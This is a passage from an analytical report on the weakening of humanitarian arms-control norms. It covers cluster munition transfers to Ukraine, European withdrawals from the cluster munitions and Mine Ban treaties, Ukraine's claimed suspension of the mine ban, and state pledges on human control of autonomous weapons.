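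According to Human Rights Watch, the weapons contain over 10 million bomblets, and Turkey made some of them under American licences. The US Army retired the M509A1 shells in 1994, along with the howitzers that fired them. Ukraine can fire the shells from the 2S7 Pion, a Soviet-designed gun of the same calibre, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye* (2026) notes. News reports put the deal at $256 million, but the figure in the notification is the original cost of the launchers, rockets and shells, and Ukraine may pay a very different amount.

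The M509A1 shells carry one of the same types of bomblet as the shells that the United States sent in 2023. If all 47,000 were fired, the failure rates from the earlier dispute would give these results:

| Failure rate | Duds from the M509A1 shells |
|---|---|
| 1% (American legal limit) | about 85,000 |
| 2.35% (Pentagon's upper figure in 2023) | about 199,000 |
| 6% (low end of the historical range) | about 508,000 |
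| 14% (high end of the historical range) | about 1,184,000 |

Nobody has published a failure rate for these shells, which are more than 30 years old. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed 64,898 duds across all the treaty's member states in 2025. Even at a 1% failure rate, these shells would leave more duds than that.

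Turkey never joined the treaty, so it is not bound by it. In 2021 Turkey wrote to the president of the convention that it had not used, produced, imported or transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. It could drop that statement of intention without anyone's consent. The notification also names three Turkish companies, MKE, ASFAT and ARCA, the first two of which are state-owned. *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* (Nazli, 2026) reports that Turkish officials denied these two were involved, though their involvement would not breach the treaty.

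The United States is also free under the treaty to approve the deal, as are two American firms, Pansophico and Patriot Defense Group, to help carry it out. American law is stricter than the treaty. The export restrictions still apply, and Human Rights Watch said it was not publicly known whether President Donald Trump's administration had waived them. Congress could have blocked the deal by passing a joint resolution within 15 days, but the deadline passed while both chambers were in recess, the House until 31 August and the Senate until 14 September.

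The treaty does not prohibit Ukraine from accepting or firing the weapons. The ordinary law of war still prohibits both Ukraine and Russia from attacking civilians or firing indiscriminately.

Bulgaria is the only state in the notification that belongs to the treaty. The weapons are to reach Ukraine partly through a private Bulgarian company, VTIC International, but the notification does not describe its role. The treaty does not directly bind the company, but it requires each member state to prevent and punish prohibited activity by people under its jurisdiction. In 2015, Bulgaria passed a law to implement the treaty.

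If the shells crossed Bulgaria, that would conflict with the government's declared view that the treaty bans transit. If VTIC bought the shells and sold them on, it would be making a transfer that Bulgaria has to prevent. If it only arranged the deal from an office in Bulgaria, the assistance clause would probably cover its work. Article 21, which lets a member's "nationals" take part in military cooperation with states outside the treaty, would be a weak defence. Brokering an arms sale is a doubtful example of military cooperation, and Bulgaria is one of the states that say Article 21 does not excuse assistance with prohibited acts.

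So far, nothing shows that Bulgaria has broken the treaty. A foreign government's notification doesn't prove that Bulgarian officials approved the company's role or even knew about it, and they could still refuse to allow it. Bulgaria has also taken its obligations seriously, and in 2023 it finished destroying 6,862 cluster munitions of its own. If Bulgaria stopped VTIC, the weapons might still reach Ukraine through the other firms, but it would have shown that the assistance clause can restrain members even when it doesn't bind the suppliers.

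Ukraine's ambassador to Turkey said in late August that talks about the sale were continuing. Russia had already asked Washington and Ankara for explanations. Russia's foreign ministry said the shipment would cause more casualties without significantly changing the war, according to Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show*. The ministry may well be right about casualties, but Russia was still firing cluster munitions at Ukrainian cities.

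The official justification for this deal was weaker than the one given in 2023, when Biden's officials described a temporary solution to an emergency. The 2026 notification said that Turkey wanted to reduce its stock of older weapons, that Ukraine wanted more firepower against the invasion, and that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type." The earlier transfers had become part of the case for a new one. A government that felt strong pressure from the norm would probably have said more, although a short official form is not the place for a full defence, and this one did say that the department had considered human rights and arms control.

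The deal might never have become public. Nazli relays a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet that suppliers, with Washington's tacit approval, often split sensitive shipments into batches too small to require a notification. Turkey failed to do this, which the newspaper's sources blamed on incompetence. If suppliers do often split shipments this way, the public record may leave out other transfers.

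### Casualties, production and use since 2023

Mines Action Canada reports that the Cluster Munition Monitor 2026 recorded 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. The previous edition recorded 314 casualties worldwide for 2024. Some of the increase may come from better recording, because the 2024 total left out casualties from about 40 attacks in Ukraine where the number of casualties was unknown.

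These figures are a poor measure of the effect of the American transfers. Russian attacks account for many of the known casualties in Ukraine. A missile strike on Sumy in April 2025 killed 35 people and wounded 117, and an attack on Kyiv in June reportedly killed 30 and injured 172. Russia was using cluster munitions before the transfers and never accepted the ban. Casualties from Ukrainian shells are harder to count because many of the shells land in areas that Russia controls.

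Iran, Myanmar and Thailand have also used cluster munitions since mid-2025, and none of them belongs to the treaty. Three Iranian attacks on Israel killed at least eight people, The National (2026) reported. Thailand's army said it had aimed only at military targets in Cambodia, without denying that it had used the weapon. Russia has a supplier too, since North Korean cluster munitions turned up in Ukraine in 2025.

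Production may be a better sign of how much the norm influences countries outside the treaty. Elbit Systems, which had bought Israel's last known manufacturer, said in 2020 that it had stopped making cluster munitions. Companies in Singapore and the United States had also stopped, partly because investors asked about prohibited weapons. In September 2025, however, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the Pentagon, which gave one Israeli manufacturer a reason to resume work that another had given up. The US Army had earlier approved an Israeli-designed shell that releases nine submunitions, and described the programme behind it as a search for "policy-compliant munitions". Nine is below the treaty's limit of ten, but that alone does not exempt the shell from the ban.

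Members of the treaty have done much better. All 42 that declared stockpiles have destroyed them, a total of 1.49 million munitions. France belongs to the treaty, so the organisers of the 2024 Eurosatory arms fair near Paris shut down Indian and South Korean displays of cluster munitions after campaigners complained.

Someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. Mali is a state party, so the claim that no member has used the weapon since 2008 needs qualifying. Handicap International says there are no reports or allegations of use by any member. Human Rights Watch (2026) says only that there has been no confirmed use, and that nobody could establish who used the weapons in Mali. Human Rights Watch's more cautious wording is better. If Mali's army was responsible, this was the first time a member is known to have broken the ban on use. If the army's Russian allies were responsible,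 Mali may have broken the assistance clause, and if a rebel group was, Mali is the victim.

### The American vote and Lithuania's exit

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution supporting the convention. In December 2025, 138 states voted for it, and only Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had abstained the year before and had never opposed the resolution until then. The resolution received fewer votes than the 148 in 2023, though attendance also affects these totals. In 2024 only 121 states voted in favour, largely because many supporters were absent.

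The vote suggests more strongly than the transfers do that Washington now disputes the convention itself. Biden's administration had sent the weapons but had not opposed other countries' efforts to promote the ban. But the vote may not have been mainly about cluster munitions, since the United States also voted alone against the test-ban treaty that year.

Lithuania went further and became the first state to leave the convention. It had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions, and in 2015 it was lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution on the convention. In July 2024 its government decided to withdraw. It gave formal notice that September and ceased to be a member on 6 March 2025.

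Lithuania had a serious argument for leaving the treaty. It borders Belarus and Russia's Kaliningrad region, and none of its neighbours on NATO's eastern flank had joined the treaty. Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine, and Lithuania said that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". It followed the treaty's exit procedure, and promised to choose munitions with self-destruct features and to obey the law of war. These promises replace the ban with reliability and careful use, though the treaty's members had decided that neither was enough.

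At least 47 states expressed concern or regret about Lithuania's decision to leave. At their meeting in September 2024, the other members acknowledged its sovereign right to do so, urged it to reconsider and offered dialogue. They clearly defended the norm, but only after Lithuania had given notice.

Lithuania cited Russia's conduct as its reason for leaving, not the American transfers, so nobody can show that the transfers caused its exit. They may have made it easier, because Lithuania's most important ally was supplying the same weapon when Lithuania was leaving the treaty in 2024. Lithuania had already shown doubt in discussions around the convention's review conference of 2020–2021, when it joined Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan in citing Article 21 to argue against condemning all new use of cluster munitions. It therefore disputed how the convention applied before leaving it, which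 is the sequence that worries Deitelhoff and Zimmermann. The other four countries are still members.

Within a month after Lithuania's exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect, Lithuania and four other European Union states had announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

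## Antipersonnel landmines: from transfers to treaty withdrawals

Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, but it does belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. When the United States began sending it antipersonnel mines in November 2024, Ukraine was therefore the state breaking a treaty.

### The ban and its exit rule

Governments wrote the Mine Ban Treaty outside the usual UN talks, where any single state could block a decision and the main users of mines had done so. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in October 1996 by inviting governments back to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a finished ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty, and it took effect in March 1999.

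The ban applies "under any circumstances" and covers any mine that a person can set off by touching or coming near it. Anti-tank mines, which need a vehicle to set them off, remain legal. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. They cannot attach reservations to the treaty. 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

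The assistance clause covers help given "in any way", and American officials took this wording seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) reports that in 2022 one official said the United States could not join the treaty because South Korea relies on minefields along its border with North Korea, and a member could not help defend them.

A member can leave by giving six months' notice and explaining why. But if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold when armies would most want mines. As a side effect, the rule gives a government expecting an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

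### American mines for a member state

The Biden administration announced its first transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine on 20 November 2024 and another on 2 December. Neither announcement gave types or quantities, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted, but White House officials told campaigners that Ukraine would get three systems. Landmine Monitor (2024), the research arm of the campaign against mines, describes them as an artillery shell, ADAM, that scatters 36 mines; a box that soldiers put in place and fire by radio; and a launcher for vehicles and helicopters that scatters mostly anti-tank mines.

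Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said Ukraine needed the mines because Russia was now sending soldiers ahead on foot to open the way for its armoured vehicles. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called them essential.

No treaty barred the United States from sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, but its own policy did. In June 2022, President Biden promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce anyone" outside the Korean Peninsula to do what the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits, in effect copying the treaty's assistance clause into a voluntary pledge. The pledge held for 29 months, until the administration approved the transfers in November 2024. White House officials said that month that the policy remained in place, and the administration described the transfers as a "limited exception" to it, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

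Ukraine's breach was clearer, because a treaty member may not make, acquire or use antipersonnel mines. Austin said publicly that Ukraine was already making them. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, called the American decision "very problematic" because of Ukraine's treaty obligations, as reported in PBS's *U.S. will allow Ukraine to use American-supplied antipersonnel land mines*. States at the treaty members' meeting in Cambodia that month also expressed concern, according to Handicap International's *Statement on the US second landmine transfer* (2024).

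### Whether "non-persistent" mines escape the objection

American officials stressed that these mines were "non-persistent". A battery powers the fuse, so the mine cannot go off once the battery runs down, which takes between four hours and two weeks. The mine is supposed to destroy itself before then, after either four or 48 hours, depending on which of the two kinds of ADAM shell carried it.

If the mechanism works, these mines cannot explode under someone decades after they are laid. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Austin called them far safer than the mines Ukraine was making for itself and said American officials had talked to the Ukrainians about recording where they laid them. An American official told Defense One (2024) that few if any of Russia's mines in Ukraine were non-persistent, so eastern Ukraine would need clearing whatever the United States did.

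The self-destruct mechanism does not always work. American forces scattered 117,634 self-destructing mines over Kuwait and Iraq in 1991. Congress's auditors later found that the mines had failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported, according to FCNL (2022), a Quaker lobby group that wants a complete ban. The Pentagon had put the failure rate at about one in 10,000, so the auditors' finding implies a rate of around 1.5%, or nearly 1,800 mines. Deminers have to treat each of these mines as live, because they cannot see whether its battery has died.

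At a dud rate of 1.5%, every two ADAM shells would leave about one dud in Ukraine. The Pentagon's figure for the cluster shells it had been sending since 2023 implied about two duds per shell. The comparison is rough because aircraft dropped most of the Gulf War mines and the ones sent to Ukraine were at least 25 years old. Still, anyone who accepted the cluster shells would find it hard to cite duds as a reason to reject the mines.

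But people also object to mines because a civilian can set one off as easily as a soldier can. This is also true of non-persistent mines while they are live, and they blow up at times people nearby can't predict. FCNL quotes a Ukrainian whose farm Russia had covered with self-destructing mines. They went off roughly every 50 minutes through the day and into the night.

The label therefore addresses most of the objection about harm after the war but little of the objection about harm during it. How much that matters depends on where the mines land. Two weeks of danger may hurt no civilians on a stretch of front that residents have fled, but could hurt many in an inhabited village.

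The label makes no difference to Ukraine's legal position. During the treaty negotiations, the United States asked for an exemption for self-destructing mines, and the other governments refused. The United States kept the distinction in its own policy.

### Thirty years of American reversals

The Congressional Research Service follows American policy up to the transfers, and Abramson describes the latest change.

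| Date | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | No persistent mines except in Korea's demilitarized zone |
| 2004 | G. W. Bush | No persistent mines anywhere after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | No mines of any kind, and no help to others with them, outside the Korean Peninsula |
| January 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use non-persistent mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| June 2022 | Biden | Return to the Obama limits |
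| November 2024 | Biden | "Limited exception" for Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump | Biden's policy rescinded; commanders may again use non-persistent mines anywhere |

US practice changed much less than US announced policy. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and making them in 1997. Apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, it has not used them since 1991. Although it never joined the treaty, it kept most of the treaty's rules for about three decades, under presidents who disagreed about them. The president with the stricter policy then ended the export ban, the most consistent part of that record, by transferring mines to Ukraine.

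### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. In a joint statement published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence (2025), they said the security situation in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced its plan to leave on 1 April. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates when the five countries submitted their withdrawal notices.

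| Country | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Part of the case for leaving was military. Laurynas Kasčiūnas, a former Lithuanian defence minister, told the public broadcaster LRT (2025) that if antipersonnel mines did not protect Lithuania's anti-tank mines, Russian soldiers could walk up and remove them. FCNL answers that mines do little good, and cites the auditors' finding that the Pentagon had no data showing that its mines hurt Iraqi forces in 1991. But the Americans were attacking fast across open desert in 1991, and a small army trying to slow an invasion at its border might get far more use out of mines.

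The withdrawing countries also said that Russia had never joined the treaty. Lithuania's chief of defence, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, argued that a country that follows rules its adversary ignores ends up in "a loser's position" (LRT's *Mine ban convention ties hands of the military* (2025)). This is an unusual first-mover claim because Russia never promised to give up mines, and all five countries knew that when they joined. BASIC, a British security think tank, points out that Finland gave up its mines despite Russia's refusal and despite a widespread belief that Finnish defence depended on them. Russia's absence from the treaty therefore cannot explain why anyone left in 2025, though its use of mines in Ukraine might.

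The five states leaving the treaty still speak of it with respect. Finland's government said it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. The five also promised to obey the law of war, and an older protocol still requires them to mark minefields and use mines that detectors can find. But Justinas Žilinskas, a Lithuanian law professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Leaving Ottawa* (2025) that the few members of Lithuania's parliament who abstained argued only that mines don't work, and none raised a humanitarian objection.

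Finland expects its first domestically made landmines in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) warns of the danger to civilians. A million mines would be about 750 per kilometre of Finland's border with Russia. Lithuania and Poland also plan to make mines.

### Ukraine's suspension

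Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the treaty, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Under the exit rule, the withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July, Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

The treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's best argument comes from the general law of treaties, which in rare cases lets a state suspend a treaty after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. But the drafters plainly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule for members who want to leave during one. That rule would be pointless if a member could suspend the treaty whenever it was invaded. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful. In December 2025 the treaty's members, meeting without Ukraine, affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension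 of its operation".

Ukraine clearly cannot legally leave the treaty during the war, though it has a stronger military reason to do so than its neighbours, which could withdraw because they had not been invaded. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of mines gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

### What caused the withdrawals

The five governments may have withdrawn from the mine ban treaty because the American transfers made mines acceptable again, because Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty set an example, or simply because they feared Russia. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

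| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Finland's armed forces begin to assess whether they need mines again |
| 18 July 2024 | Lithuania's parliament votes to leave the cluster munitions treaty |
| 20 November 2024 | The United States announces mines for Ukraine |
| 27 November 2024 | Finland's prime minister tells Nordic and Baltic colleagues of a "serious discussion" |
| 11 December 2024 | Lithuania's defence minister calls for a debate on leaving |
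| 23 January 2025 | The Latvian and Estonian defence ministers express doubts |
| 18 March 2025 | The Baltic states and Poland recommend leaving |

Finland's review was already months old when Washington announced the transfers, so they did not start the process. The other governments said they were following Finland. Estonia's prime minister said so almost word for word, according to AFP's *Finland mulls reintroduction of banned anti-personnel mines* (2024), and Kasčiūnas opened the Lithuanian debate by citing the Finnish one (LRT's *Outgoing minister calls for Lithuania's withdrawal from convention banning mines* (2024)). The transfers could still have helped the process along later. Finland's top general publicly called for a discussion of mines in the same week as the American announcement, but the dates alone do not show whether that was a coincidence.

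Lithuania's earlier exit is a slightly better candidate. It showed that a NATO member could leave a humanitarian arms treaty and face little more than expressions of regret, and Žilinskas says Lithuania had the same reasons both times. But Lithuania did not rely on that precedent alone. In January 2025 its State Defence Council discussed leaving the mine ban and postponed a decision until it had consulted allies, as LRT's *Lithuania's partners hesitant about exiting mine ban convention* (2025) reported.

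Latvia and Estonia are the most informative cases. They were still hesitating in late January, even after both American transfers and Lithuania's vote on cluster munitions. Eight weeks later they had decided. In between, President Donald Trump's new administration had cast doubt on its commitment to defend Europe, and in early March it briefly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Žilinskas names Russia and uncertainty about American protection as Lithuania's two main reasons. The two months of consultations might have ended the same way under any American president.

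The geography of the withdrawals supports the Russian explanation. Every government could see the American transfers, but only countries bordering Russia left the treaty. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence noted one exception, Norway, which borders Russia but stayed. Norway's border is short and Arctic, and the conference that adopted the treaty met in Oslo, so Norway had less to fear and was more attached to the ban. Its decision shows at least that bordering Russia was not enough to make a country leave.

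Fear of Russia also does not easily explain why the withdrawals came three years after the full-scale invasion began. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a November 2026 study from the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), offers a reason for Finland's delay. It lists political shifts in Finland and the United States among the causes, along with Finnish demography and economics, but gives most weight to changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, which took time because they came from watching the war.

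The Russian threat best explains why these countries left, and doubt about the United States may explain why they did so in the spring of 2025. The transfers probably mattered mainly because they left Washington in no position to object. The instructions for the Finnish review of 2024 and the records of the regional consultations in early 2025 would provide better evidence. If ministers discussed the American mines or the mild response to Lithuania's first exit, the threat was not the only reason for leaving. An exit by a country that faces no comparable threat, or a refusal by the five to return if Russia became less dangerous, would also suggest that the precedents themselves influence states' decisions.

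### Casualties, use and membership in 2026

Landmine Monitor 2026 counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. According to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), that is 10% more than the year before and the highest total since 2020. About 84% were civilians.

These casualties are weak evidence about the impact of the withdrawals, none of which took effect before the last days of 2025. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, largely because people were returning to mined homes after the fall of the Assad government. Both figures come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

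The Monitor found new use of antipersonnel mines by the forces of Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine. Of these five states, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups in a dozen countries used mines too. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new production and acquisition are also undermining the ban.

The treaty bound 166 states before the withdrawals. It now binds 162, including Lebanon, which has since joined despite its own long experience of war with a neighbour outside the treaty.

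### Open exit or quiet breach

The five states that left the treaty and Ukraine wanted antipersonnel mines for much the same reason. The five gave notice and waited six months before starting to acquire mines, while Ukraine made and accepted them when it was still a member and declared its suspension only months afterwards.

Quiet breach is in some ways better for the norm than withdrawal. Ukraine is still a member, so it still has to clear its land and report on its mines, other members can keep asking it to comply, and it will not have to rejoin after the war. A state that withdraws has none of these obligations, and its parliament would have to vote to rejoin. Five withdrawals at once also make a sixth easier, because that government would not be leaving alone.

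For the countries that stay in the treaty, a tolerated breach is probably worse than an open exit. An exit leaves the rule unchanged but covering fewer countries. If the other members had accepted Ukraine's suspension, each of them would have gained a right to drop the ban when attacked, and the treaty would have become a promise not to lay mines in peacetime. An open exit also lets outsiders see exactly who has dropped which commitment, as did the AI company Anthropic's published revision of its commitment to pause.

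The members' response in December 2025 roughly matched this reasoning. They flatly rejected the suspension but expressed only "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Their complaint was reasonable, since a lawful withdrawal can still be a serious loss, and some of the mild wording came from military allies of the withdrawing states.

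Those alliances may cause the next dispute. Finland and Sweden plan to defend themselves together, but Sweden is still bound by the Mine Ban Treaty and, according to FOI, reads it strictly. The treaty has no equivalent of the cluster munitions treaty's Article 21 on joint operations. Swedish officers will have to decide whether they may help plan a defensive line that includes Finnish mines, transport the mines, or ask Finnish troops to hold ground behind them. FOI expects the allies to need solutions quickly, and the easiest would be to narrow the meaning of "assist" in the treaty.

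## Autonomous weapons: what states promised about human control

Governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Swedish and Finnish officials, by contrast, agree on what a mine is, though they may come to disagree about what "assist" means. "Autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, finds and attacks targets without further human decisions. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so states' promises about them appear in an internal Pentagon order, a few declarations and several summit texts.

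### The promises and their wording

The oldest of the main promises is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" does not mean a fixed level. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, without approving each target.

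The other promises come from groups of states. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and the Netherlands hosted the first of three summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) that year. The nuclear powers have made separate pledges about nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | Key words | Who accepted it | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2012 and 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Defense Department | Designs that leave commanders no judgment, as the department defines it |
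| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | "human oversight of the use of AI systems" | About 60 states, including the US and China | Military AI that nobody oversees |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" military AI | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Fielding high-risk systems without senior review |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | "human judgment and control over the use of force" | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Use of force with no human involvement |
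| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 of 85 states attending, without the US or China | Weapons for which nobody answers |
| Nuclear pledge, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | US, Britain and France | Automated launch, and launch on an alarm that no person has checked |
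| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | US and China | Automated launch |

A government could comply with every non-nuclear text in this table and still send drones to hunt enemy soldiers across a marked area, if generals had approved the design and an officer had chosen the area. The texts mainly rule out negligence, such as fielding a weapon that nobody has tested.

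The two nuclear pledges are much clearer, because they concern one decision that very few people can make. The 2022 pledge covers the systems that inform a president as well as the order to fire, while the Chinese-American statement covers only the decision. Russia has not joined either. The first American draft of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, contained nearly the same sentence as the 2022 pledge, but the United States removed it before other states endorsed the text that November.

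### American policy since 2025

The Pentagon's directive was still in force in early 2026, after the change of president in January 2025. But it is only department policy, and Congress just asks the Pentagon to report any changes to it.

The United States has changed more clearly in what it will support abroad. It endorsed the summit texts of 2023 and 2024 but not the one of 2026. It voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but against the latest ones in 2025 and 2026. The later resolutions asked for more. The 2025 text urged states to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A government could consistently welcome a debate but oppose a treaty. However, the 2026 summit text was no more binding than the earlier two, so its content does not explain why the United States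 declined to sign.

The US also changed its tone at home in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy arguing that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy also aimed to remove AI companies' own limits on military use from the department's contracts.

### How air defence lowered the standard

Diplomats began discussing human control in Geneva in 2014. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that armed forces had by then spent decades settling in practice how much control is enough.

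From the 1960s, low-flying missiles gave ships' crews too little time to react, so engineers automated the work one task at a time, first detecting and tracking a target and later recognising it. By the late 1970s, the American Phalanx gun could track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. The crew still supervised, either "in the loop", where the weapon waits for a person's approval, or "on the loop", where it fires unless a person stops it. But after hours with nothing to do, a supervisor may get a few seconds to judge a recommendation they cannot check. Bode links these conditions to five disasters, in which air defences shot down three airliners and, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, twice hit friendly forces.

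Loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area, look for a target and crash into it, stretched the idea of human control further. The ones Bode and a colleague studied, all for use against people, can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. At the longest range, the target could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres, three times the size of Luxembourg. The person who launches the drone may not know what it will hit. Most manufacturers say that a person approves the strike, but many of their products seem able to attack without approval.

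AI programs that suggest targets to human officers formally leave the decision to a person. Bode warns that people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and to prefer acting over waiting. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often took about 20 seconds to approve a target that a program named Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database.

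Bode concludes that states came to accept reduced human control as appropriate, without anyone intending it. When governments later promised to keep humans in control, "human control" already meant that a tired operator had five seconds to decide whether to press "approve".

The Pentagon's directive partly bears this out, because it exempts supervised defences against sudden attack from the senior review, but only if they fire at equipment, such as missiles. American officials evidently thought that letting a machine shoot down missiles did not automatically justify letting it shoot people, so decades of air defence had not settled the question of machines shooting people, which worries most governments. The accidents are also ambiguous evidence. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading it as diving, although the ship's computers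 correctly showed it climbing, so more automation might have saved the passengers.

Bode's process differs slightly from redefinition, as when Germany's lawyers argued in 1915 that a gas cylinder was not a projectile, because nobody had to argue that an operator with five seconds was in control. States have also deliberately narrowed definitions. In 2018 China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but proposed to define them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing under the ban. British military doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's intent, which no machine of the time could do.

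The Geneva negotiators may have left another gap. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. If a machine must do all three, this description excludes a drone that steers itself into a tank that a soldier has picked on a screen. That seems reasonable if the soldier chose the tank, but it is less reasonable if the soldier only confirmed that the drone's suggestion looks like a tank.

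### Autonomous weapons in partners' wars

The best-known case involves the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish firm STM. In March 2021, UN experts monitoring Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating fighters a year earlier with weapons that included the drone. The experts called it a lethal autonomous weapon and said its programming let it attack without a data link to an operator. STM replied that an operator performs the whole mission. But Bode points out that STM had advertised the drone before the report as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

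The experts did not show that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets, and no one can tell from wreckage which mode a drone was in. Their finding that sending the drone to Libya had violated the UN arms embargo was firmer, but the embargo also covered weapons with no autonomy, such as rifles.

Israeli loitering munitions raise the same problem of evidence. Azerbaijan bought the Harop from Israel Aerospace Industries and used it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016 and 2020. An operator can watch through the Harop's camera and call off the attack. The Harpy, an older model from the same maker, homes in on radar signals by itself, and the Red Cross treats it as an autonomous weapon. The Harop's sale and use are well documented, but film of an exploding launcher does not show how involved a person was in the strike.

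Companies supplying Ukraine have described their products openly. In July 2025 the American company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. A pilot picks a target, and the kit keeps the drone on course even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The German company Helsing has supplied strike drones with similar abilities and says a person makes the critical decisions. Ukraine has strong reasons to want these systems, because jamming stops a large share of its ordinary drones and the targets they miss often go on to kill people.

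Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, pointed to media accounts of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that such use has been limited to a few instances. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find its own targets using a computer module from the American firm Nvidia. If this claim, which comes from Russia's enemy, is right, an ordinary commercial part gave the drone this ability, and no government had to approve an arms shipment.

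None of these suppliers clearly broke a promise about human control. The commitments contain no assistance clause, and under the Pentagon's directive, exports of autonomous weapons go through the ordinary export reviews. Governments have little need to work through partners here, because they have promised so little themselves. Supplying partners matters more because, as Bode describes, partners at war try out the weapons first, and what their soldiers find acceptable in combat may become the standard for armies at peace.

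### Pointing at rivals

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said they would offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. In 2021 a commission created by Congress had advised against seeking a global ban, partly because it expected any Russian or Chinese promises to be empty. According to *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026), the American delegation similarly argued in Geneva in November 2026 that a binding treaty would leave adversaries who ignored it without competition.

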